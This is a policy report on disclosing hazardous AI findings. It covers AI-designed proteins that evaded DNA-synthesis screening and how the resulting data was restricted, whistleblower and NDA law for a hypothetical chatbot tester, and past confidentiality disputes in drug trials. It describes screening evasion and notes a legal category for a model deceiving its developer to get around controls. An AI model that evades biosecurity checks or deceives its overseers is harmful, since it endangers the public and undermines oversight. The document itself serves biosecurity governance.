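| Autumn 2023 | DNA companies, a few officials and other trusted contacts | The first results |
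| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | A confidential team that included makers of screening software | Test data for developing the patches |
| July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | The flaw, details of the patches and where to get them |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with many details left out |
| October 2025 | The public, and approved researchers | The *Science* paper, with restricted data on request |

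The public therefore waited more than a year, compared with the 90 days common for software. Wittmann said the team had drafted and expanded the paper within a few months and spent most of the remaining time deciding what to publish and how. A DNA seller outside the consortium may not have heard of the problem until the preprint appeared.

The patches have held up fairly well. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. The paper also cites laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools studied may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and evades the patched software. Better design tools could change this, and Diggans would like someone to repeat the original study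 every six months.

### What the researchers named and what they withheld

The published accounts reveal that the flaw existed, which companies helped with the study, who worked on the repair and that ricin was the first toxin tested. Integrated DNA Technologies publicises its own part in the work. David Relman, by contrast, could not tell readers which chatbot he tested or who made it.

The DNA companies had more reason to accept publicity than the company that hired Relman, because they had helped repair the flaw and their employees were among the study's authors. Still, the study suggests that a serious biological hazard does not always require the companies involved to stay anonymous, since their names gave an attacker little help once the patches were available.

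The 2026 follow-up reports results for "Provider 1" to "Provider 4", without identifying the provider behind each program. Provider 3's patched program missed many dangerous sequences in the harder test, and Provider 4's raised many false alarms. The paper warns that such differences are a risk for DNA companies choosing software, but a company can't tell from it which program to avoid. Naming the weakest program would have shown an attacker which provider's checks to try. That risk justified a delay in naming it, although upgraded versions existed by the time the paper came out.

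The restricted material from the 2025 study falls into three groups: the altered protein sequences, those sequences combined with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code. To sort the data, the researchers considered how much each item would help someone who already had everything publicly available.

This comparison let them publish more than they had first thought safe. The *Science* paper includes much of the information missing from the December 2024 preprint. Even so, some protein designers told Tessa Alexanian, one of the study's authors, that the preprint's data made it more convincing than earlier warnings.

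*Science* rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech. The peer reviewers wanted some of the withheld details, so the team needed a way to share them without making them public.

### How IBBIS handles requests

The team gave the restricted material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva where Alexanian is a technical lead. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material they will receive.

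That agreement includes nondisclosure terms, but they restrict people who receive hazardous data, and the public can already read about the flaw and the repair. The NDAs that chatbot testers sign often cover the flaw and the repair as well as the hazardous data.

Alexanian said most people with a legitimate reason should be able to get the data. An applicant needs a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake.

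The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the danger subsides, and to pass the archive to another trusted organisation if it can no longer run the scheme. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the work permanently. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally accept tiered access for an information hazard. The same team used IBBIS again for the restricted data from its 2026 paper.

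### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Scientists and officials had tried to arrange something similar more than a decade earlier. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers were about how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a rough guide to how flu behaves in people.

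That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to enforce its advice. The government said it would find a way to give the details to people who needed them, and the editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend heavily on seeing a written plan.

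Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. They thought redaction made sense only with a system for sharing the missing parts, and no workable one was ready in time. Nobody had settled who would hold the details or decide who could have them. Export law was another obstacle, because it generally exempts published research but can require a licence to send unpublished details across a border. The Dutch government made Fouchier get a licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

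In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

Horvitz's team had advantages that the board lacked. It started thinking about secrecy before it wrote the paper, and it had time to find an organisation to hold the data and money to pay for it. Its problem was also easier, because a few software makers could patch their products within weeks, while nobody could make people immune to a new flu that quickly. In the flu case, health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks, such as Indonesia and Egypt, also had an urgent reason to know which changes in the virus to look for.

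### Could IBBIS's model work for chatbot transcripts?

A similar scheme for Ruth Hale, the invented virologist, would start with a public notice that named the chatbot, rated how serious its answer was and reported whether the company had fixed the problem. Vetted readers could see the transcript, including the pathogen's name. A list of which products answered which dangerous questions would need tighter control, like the record of the sequences that the screening software had missed.

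The developer shouldn't hold the archive, because it could refuse access to its critics. A government institute has better security, but some people would hesitate to rely on it. For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a study for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who had run or considered managed access in the life sciences. Some warned that scientists abroad might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government. A nonprofit such as IBBIS seems a better choice. Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to others about similar arrangements for their hazardous data, though it would need to add people who understand chatbots and attack planning.

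Vetting the readers would require little that is new. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three levels of identity checks for users of biological AI tools, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules for banks. OpenAI already vets institutions that want more detailed biology answers than the public can get. According to its *Life science research special access program*, the company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use, but only select institutions with service agreements can apply. That restriction is reasonable for a customer programme, but it would be a bad way to choose who may examine evidence against OpenAI.

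An individual tester couldn't bear the cost. One small organisation that Carter and Butchello interviewed expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and money on lawyers and export-control advice. AI developers could pay into a common endowment. A company can threaten to cancel an annual grant after an embarrassing report, but it can't easily take back an endowment.

The biggest obstacle is the testers' contracts. Horvitz's team placed its data with IBBIS, but under terms like OpenAI's, Hale would need permission to give an archive her transcript, even if every reader there had passed a security check. Developers would have to add a contract clause allowing testers to deposit hazardous findings. Without one, the archive would mostly receive answers from products already on the market, which scientists like Kevin Esvelt can already give to journalists.

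Speed would also be a difficulty, because developers replace chatbots so often that a product could disappear before a process as slow as Microsoft's had finished. An archive could still help outsiders judge later whether a company had responded properly, but it could influence a repair only if a few expert readers had been approved in advance.

A transcript is also harder to check than a set of sequences, which anyone with access can rerun through the screening software. Carter and Butchello recommend giving vetted people online access to risky biological tools, so that the developer keeps control of the model. A chatbot developer could do the same with an old checkpoint, which would let a second virologist repeat Hale's test.

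### A four-level disclosure ladder

Even without an archive, testers could explain their omissions better. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder to reconcile openness with information hazards and commercial confidentiality. Researchers who use it to withhold something should list what they left out and justify each omission. They should also describe how others could get access, what they have done to reduce the risk, and what would lead them to reconsider.

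Readers of the newspaper story about Hale would then know which of the missing names the company could supply. It would also be harder to present an embarrassing omission as a safety measure, since the tester would have to give a reason for it and a condition for lifting it.

The proposal is for research papers, so newspapers wouldn't have to follow it, and a strict NDA might forbid the tester to publish even the list. Navaie tried the wider scoring system, which includes the ladder, on eight published papers and reported a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 being perfect agreement. The result suggests that people can apply the system consistently, but it doesn't show whether researchers would disclose more.

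### Who would be shut out?

Managed access gives a small committee power over who can check a result. At IBBIS, Alexanian also helped write the study whose data the organisation guards, so a scientist who thinks the study is wrong has to apply to a co-author's employer. Giving reasons for each refusal helps, but the applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS, so an outside appeal panel would be fairer. An archive of chatbot transcripts would need such a panel even more, since AI companies might fund the archive.

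Access is also likely to be unequal, because a professor at a famous university can prove an affiliation in minutes, while an independent researcher has to explain not having one. One person told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Carter and Butchello would reserve the stricter checks for riskier material. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, similarly proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data and regularly reassessing the limits. Both ideas would reduce the number of people who have to apply, but those who still had to would be treated unequally. However, outsiders currently get no access at all to most transcripts under an NDA.

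A more basic objection is that restricting the data is pointless, because the design tools in the Microsoft study were open source and a capable attacker could repeat the work. Alexanian answers that the finished sequences or code would still save an attacker work. That seems right, but the benefit of restricting the data depends on how much work it would save, which will shrink as design tools become easier to use. IBBIS will therefore have to use its power to declassify, or legitimate researchers will eventually have to apply for data that an attacker could quickly produce.

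## What the law lets an outside tester report

Some laws could let Ruth Hale, a hypothetical virologist, report a chatbot's dangerous answer without the developer's permission. Hale is a professor who tested the chatbot as a paid contractor, and it is now on sale. Her test and what the company told her about its fix give her good reason to think the product is still dangerous, but no exception in her NDA covers her situation.

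Most whistleblower protection covers confidential reports to an official, and very little covers interviews with a newspaper. Much of this protection also applies only to someone who suspects that a company has broken the law. Selling a chatbot that gives dangerous answers may be reckless, but it is often hard to identify a law that the company has broken.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, would help Hale if she were an employee of the company. It forbids developers of very large models to make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to suspect that anyone broke the law.

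A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, which is close to what David Relman described.

However, SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition does not mention contractors, and Hale did this kind of work as a consultant. A California Assembly committee analysis also described the protections as being for developers' employees.

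She could argue that she was legally an employee, whatever her contract called her. California's labour code, which contains these protections, generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. But the code has exceptions for some professionals and for dealings between businesses, and Hale has a full-time job at a university, so it would be risky for her to break her NDA relying on that argument.

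Even for covered employees, SB 53 protects only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to supervise the employee or deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

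Hale could still use the state's channel for the public. SB 53 told California's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to a portal that takes these reports in confidence. But the definition of an incident covers only four situations:

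- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk has actually caused harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

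A dangerous answer in a test is none of these, because nobody has been hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. The office might read Hale's report anyway, but it is only required to review the developers' reports. SB 53 also doesn't protect members of the public from an NDA, so Hale could break her contract by sending the report.

The definition of catastrophic risk could also limit what a tester can report. It excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Google defended Gemini's answers to Kevin Esvelt on similar grounds, calling the information public and harmless. A chatbot that gathers scattered findings into a usable plan arguably provides something new, but a developer's lawyer would say that the findings were already published in journals.

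The public would learn little from any of these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. CalMatters (2025) concluded that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". Secrecy is reasonable for a report that contains hazardous biological information, but the exemption also covers the product's name.

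SB 53 is more useful to readers of system cards. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can redact trade secrets and material that endangers public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It doesn't have to publish the evaluators' conclusions.

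### New York

New York will soon have a similar reporting channel. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents, but the act gives individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

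Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* also lists whistleblower protection among the differences from California's law.

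An older New York employment law comes closer to covering Hale than either state's AI law does. Since January 2022, section 740 of the New York Labor Law has protected many independent contractors as well as employees. It covers reports to a public body about a practice that the worker reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. The worker usually has to try to tell the company first.

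Section 740 forbids retaliation but does not expressly cancel an NDA, so Hale might have to persuade a court that suing her over the contract was retaliation. She would also need a strong enough connection to New York, which a professor working in California for a Californian company probably lacks.

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects self-employed people and people whose work for a company has ended. Hale could report to the developer or go straight to a public authority. The authority would normally have to acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her within three months, or six in justified cases, what it was doing about it.

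The directive also covers NDAs. A person who follows its rules has not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information", as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. This protection extends to trade secrets, and no agreement can waive it. However, the directive leaves rules on classified information in place.

Banned forms of retaliation include cancelling a contract for services and blacklisting someone across an industry, which testers with few possible clients have reason to fear. If Hale showed that she had made a report and then suffered harm, the company would have to prove that it had acted for other, justified reasons. This rule helps her more if the company cancels her contract than if it just doesn't hire her again.

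Since 2 August 2026, these protections have explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch, who work on AI policy and whistleblowing. Hale still needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but she keeps her protection even if the authority finds none. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a released chatbot that readily helps with a pathogen is some evidence that its developer has failed in this duty. Americans who see the same answer would often struggle to name a comparable duty.

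Hale's protection may depend more on where she works and what law governs her contract than on what she saw. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law has to govern the professional relationship. This includes people in the EU with foreign contracts and people outside the EU with EU employment contracts. A Stanford professor with a Californian contract would probably get no protection, even if the same chatbot is sold in Paris. National laws also differ, and a 2024 European Commission report found that several countries' versions of the directive needed improvement.

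The directive sometimes protects people who go public. It would protect Hale if she had first reported to an authority and it had taken no appropriate action within the time allowed. It would also protect her if she went public immediately, provided she reasonably believed that the breach might be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. A pandemic would certainly be irreversible damage, but the developer could argue that many steps separate a chatbot's answer from an outbreak, and could cite the mixed results of the laboratory trials. Koivula and Koch warn that countries have implemented the public disclosure option differently and that people often see it as a last resort.

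Even then, Hale would be protected only for disclosing what she reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach. That could well include the product's name and her reasons for thinking the repair had failed. She would find it much harder to justify giving a newspaper the pathogen's name or the full transcript.

### The AI Office's two forms

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has its own reporting channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors among its intended users.

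Besides suspected violations, the tool invites reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Hale could therefore report a dangerous answer without identifying a broken rule. But the directive would protect her only if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Anonymity might not help much if she was one of three virologists who tested the model.

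A scientist who got the same answer while using the model as an ordinary customer, and who had never worked for the developer, couldn't use that tool. The AI Office also has a public complaint form, described in the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. But complainants have to identify themselves, and the form excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model developers. Anyone can use California's form, but a dangerous answer doesn't count as an incident there.

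### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice, which tells developers how they can comply with the AI Act, provides more for outside evaluators than any of these laws. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to giving enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Companies can skip this for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

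A company that signs also promises not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, threaten anyone with their findings or use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI's published contract sets no deadline for approving a paper.

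Companies can take longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. In biology, a developer could often use this exception, at least until it fixes the flaw, but the exception would be a poor reason to suppress a benchmark score.

Hale may not qualify anyway. The code defines an independent evaluator as someone who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches conclusions free from its control. One modest fee probably doesn't make a salaried professor dependent, but a company that wanted to keep her quiet could argue that it does. Her test also came before release, and this promise covers evaluators who test models already on the market. She would be in a stronger position if she applied for free access and ran a new test without pay.

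The AI Office can see much more than the public. Signatories give it a report on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. The report includes at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, so other examples of the dangerous answers Hale saw might reach the office through the company's own report. An outside evaluator can also send the office information directly about the access and resources it had.

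The code separately says a healthy company doesn't retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about systemic risks from its models. This covers dangers that break no law, as Hale needs. But the code lists it only as an example of good culture, and the code is voluntary.

### Trade secrets and the NDA

American law has one protection that expressly includes contractors and consultants. It is an immunity that the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added to the federal law on trade secret theft, in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. Because of this immunity, Hale couldn't be liable under any federal or state trade secret law for telling a government official or a lawyer a trade secret in confidence, if she did so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

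Congress added the immunity late in the drafting to stop companies from bullying whistleblowers with trade secret lawsuits, as the law firm Troutman explains. A federal court first applied it in 2018, to a dismissed manager who had given her former employer's information to her lawyer, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*.

This immunity would help Hale less than it seems to. She has to suspect a violation of the law, so a warning that a product is dangerous is not enough. The official she tells must work for a US federal, state or local government, so a message to the AI Office in Brussels doesn't qualify. The immunity also blocks only claims under trade secret law. A company could still sue her under contract law for breaking her NDA, and much of what an NDA covers isn't a trade secret.

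Companies are supposed to mention the immunity in any contract that governs a contractor's use of confidential information, or at least refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that doesn't can still sue for trade secret theft, but it can't recover extra damages or its legal fees from a person it failed to notify. Hale should look for this notice before she signs.

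### When courts refuse to enforce an NDA

If a company did sue Hale over her contract, she could argue that enforcing it would be against public policy. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a court may refuse to enforce a promise when a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

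*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972) closely resembles Hale's case because it also involved outsiders whom a company had paid to measure something. A surveying firm had promised to keep its findings about an oil well confidential, but told a neighbour that its clients' well had strayed under the neighbour's land. The clients sued, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because enforcing it would have discouraged people from disclosing wrongdoing.

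Courts are also reluctant to let a contract stop witnesses from talking to a government agency. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), another appeals court would not let a drug company use settlement agreements to keep employees from communicating with the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination. But in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government lost on this point because she had copied her employer's files in bulk, and the court thought she had taken far more than she could justify.

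All three cases involved suspected lawbreaking. Hale would be asking a court to go further and excuse a disclosure about a product that may be legal. She would have the best chance if she wrote privately to a health agency, named the product, and included only as much of the transcript as officials needed. A newspaper interview would be harder to defend, because a judge could ask why a private report wouldn't have been enough.

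The bigger drawback is that Hale can't find out in advance whether the NDA is enforceable. A court decides that only after she has broken it and the company has sued, and by then she may have spent more on lawyers than she earned from the test. Many scientists in her place would keep quiet even if they thought they would probably win.

### Finding a violation to report

Hale's position improves if the developer has made a public claim that her evidence contradicts. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish. Suppose the developer states in its system card that it has fixed a serious biosecurity flaw, but has privately told Hale that the filter still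 misses half of her questions. She can then report a suspected violation to California's attorney general, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The federal trade secret immunity would then cover her, and a court would have a much better reason not to enforce her NDA. She could also go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if the false claim might have misled investors. An SEC rule forbids interfering with a person's contact with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to employees. AIWI also mentions the SEC as a possible source of protection for Americans.

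This is an indirect way to report a dangerous chatbot. It depends on what the company has published, so testers have less to contradict if the company's claims are vague. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but they can write both in fairly general terms.

In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the condition and released most former employees from it. That July, whistleblowers filed a complaint asking the SEC to investigate whether other OpenAI agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. The dispute was about employees, so it did little to settle what outside testers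 may report.

### What a subpoena changes

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. If a government agency sends one to Hale, OpenAI's researcher contract allows her to comply. Even an NDA without such a clause wouldn't normally excuse her from answering, though a court could limit who sees the material.

Hale's lawyer could tell an agency that a client has relevant information and would answer a subpoena. The lawyer would have to be careful, because even the existence of the test may be confidential. The agency would also need a legal basis for the subpoena, which again raises the problem of finding a law that the company might have broken.

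The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has found such a basis in its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

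Those demands could reach testers' findings. A request for documents about safeguards might cover a biologist's report and the company's emails about whether to act on it. The biologist wouldn't have to break an NDA or even know about the request. Nothing public indicates that the FTC has asked for biology tests in particular.

A company can't hand over records it doesn't have, even under subpoena. Google DeepMind doesn't log outside testers' conversations, and OpenAI can agree not to, so an investigator who wants a transcript may have to demand it from the tester.

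Material that companies hand over under an FTC demand is generally confidential under federal law, so the public may learn about it only if the agency sues or announces a settlement. Still, a subpoena lets officials ask about a finding without depending on the company to volunteer it. A private briefing from the tester can do the same, but only if the tester is free to give one.

### The bills in Congress

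The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would fill much of the gap. It covers current and former independent contractors. It also treats "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security as a reportable violation, even if no other law forbids it.

This wording fits a case like Relman's, where the tester believes the company responded to a warning with inadequate safeguards. It fits a first warning less well, since the company hasn't had a chance to respond. Hale could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress, and no contract could waive her rights.

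The bill's remedies suit employees better than outside testers. A whistleblower who wins could get their job back and twice their lost pay, but Hale had no job at the company and may have lost only the chance of another short contract. She could still claim compensation, including legal fees. The bill forbids punishing whistleblowers through their terms of work. It doesn't explicitly mention lawsuits for breach of an NDA, though its ban on waivers should make such a lawsuit difficult to win. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that covers these lawsuits.

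The table compares the bill with existing law for a contractor like Hale.

| Law | Covers contractors | Covers a danger that breaks no other law | Protects telling the public | Effect on an NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's employee protections | Apparently not | Yes | No | Overrides it for covered employees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Many | Yes | No | Not stated |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, if EU law governs the work | No | In some cases | Overrides it |
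| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Yes | No | No | Blocks only trade secret claims |
| SEC rule | Yes | No | No | The company can't use it to block a report to the SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly | No | Can't waive the protection |

In his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, Senator Chuck Grassley argued that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs at some AI companies discourage current and former employees from approaching the government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in favour of the bill. But the bill does not seem to have moved since 15 May 2025, when it was introduced and referred to a committee. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed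 that referral as the latest action in June 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress has also been considering rules for outside evaluators. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. SB 53 gives way to federal law where they conflict, so a weak federal act could leave testers worse off than they are now.

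Federal policy currently relies on a voluntary accord that calls for independent assessments. President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed it on 6 October, according to *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). The companies largely decide what those assessments should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to test models before release and officials to agree in advance which findings will lead to which actions.

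Panjabi's list of triggers does not include a dangerous answer from a chatbot. The closest trigger is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. Hale couldn't show that with one transcript, since she is an expert herself. A government institute could use her questions in a proper trial with novices, but she would first need a safe way to tell it which chatbot to test.

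## Earlier conflicts over confidentiality in drug trials and hospital software

Long before AI developers began hiring biologists, university scientists signed contracts that let companies suppress unwelcome findings. Two of the resulting disputes, over a thyroid drug in California and a blood-disease drug in Toronto, lasted for years and left detailed records. In a third, hospitals and researchers complained that their contracts stopped them from publishing pictures of unsafe medical software, and the US government restricted such contracts.

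### Betty Dong and the thyroid drugs

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people with an underactive thyroid. It dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by claims from its manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, that competing versions weren't equivalent. To prove this, Flint paid Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare Synthroid with three competitors. Dong had recommended Synthroid, and both she and Flint expected it to outperform the others.

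*Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) describes a trial in which 22 women each took four levothyroxine products in random order. By the end of 1990, the researchers had found that the products were bioequivalent, which means that the body absorbs about the same amount of the drug from each at about the same speed.

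According to Rennie's 1997 editorial *Thyroid Storm* in the medical journal *JAMA*, Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. Boots complained to the chancellor and several department heads, but two university investigations found only minor problems. *JAMA* accepted the paper in November 1994, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before it was due to be published.

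Under the contract she had signed in 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. University lawyers at first reassured her that such clauses had never prevented publication. Then a new lawyer told her that the university would not defend her team if Boots sued.

The university's rules prohibited the clause. They gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 more if it wanted to file a patent. But until 1993 the university did not generally require central review of these contracts, so nobody stopped Dong from signing.

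While she was unable to publish, company employees published her data in another journal without crediting her team. Their reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion and listed 18 "major study limitations". One of the employees was an associate editor of the journal.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. That November the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Knoll, which by then owned Synthroid, that the company had broken the law by making misleading claims about the drug, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's study. Knoll agreed later that month to stop blocking the paper, and *JAMA* published it in April 1997, more than six years after Dong got her results.

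Knoll apologised for the delay but still disputed the conclusions. Rennie conceded the study wasn't perfect. One important hormone measurement was similar on average but differed in individual patients, which might matter to someone changing brands. Doctors could finally weigh that objection against the data.

According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), Dong's team estimated that patients would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were generic. Over six years that comes to more than $2 billion, although nobody knows how many doctors would have switched. The Daily Bruin (1997), a student newspaper, reported that Knoll reached a tentative settlement in August 1997 with people seeking compensation.

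### Nancy Olivieri's warnings to patients

Dong's findings mainly affected what patients paid, but Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, believed her patients' health was at risk. They had thalassaemia, an inherited disease that requires regular blood transfusions. The transfusions leave iron in the body, which damages organs unless a drug removes it. Olivieri was testing one such drug, deferiprone, in two trials sponsored by its manufacturer, Apotex.

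In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from the longer trial that deferiprone could stop working well over time. Apotex disagreed and saw no need to tell patients. The chair of the hospital's research ethics board sided with her and directed her to revise the information that patients received. She submitted the new forms on 20 May. Four days later Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

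In February 1997 Olivieri identified what she thought was a more serious risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver. Apotex sent more legal warnings. She told her patients and the regulators anyway, and presented her findings at a conference.

The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a committee of inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) commissioned. The committee found that the contract for one trial let Apotex control the results until a year after the trial ended. The contract for the other trial, whose data had revealed both risks, had no confidentiality clause. Apotex therefore had no contractual basis for its warnings about those data, but nobody involved seems to have realised this at the time. A biologist who signs several agreements with an AI company could make the same mistake and keep quiet about something that none of them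 covers.

The committee also argued that Olivieri had a duty to warn patients even if she turned out to be wrong about the risk. Once an investigator has a reasonable basis for thinking there is a risk, patients need to know about it, because otherwise they can't give informed consent to stay in the trial.

A doctors' mutual defence organisation provided Olivieri with lawyers, but the committee found that neither of her employers, the hospital and the University of Toronto, supported her effectively until early 1999. The university had been discussing a large donation with Apotex since 1991. In spring 1998 they agreed in principle on $30 million for the university and its teaching hospitals, though they later suspended the talks and Apotex eventually gave less.

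A review commissioned by the hospital blamed Olivieri in December 1998 for failing to report the liver risk to the ethics board. In 2000 the hospital publicly referred further allegations about her treatment of patients to Ontario's medical regulator. CAUT's committee rejected both sets of criticism. It pointed out that the trials had already ended when she identified the liver risk, so the ethics board no longer had jurisdiction. It also found that the earlier inquiries had relied on false testimony from Gideon Koren, a former collaborator. After DNA evidence identified Koren as the author of anonymous letters attacking Olivieri, he had admitted sending them.

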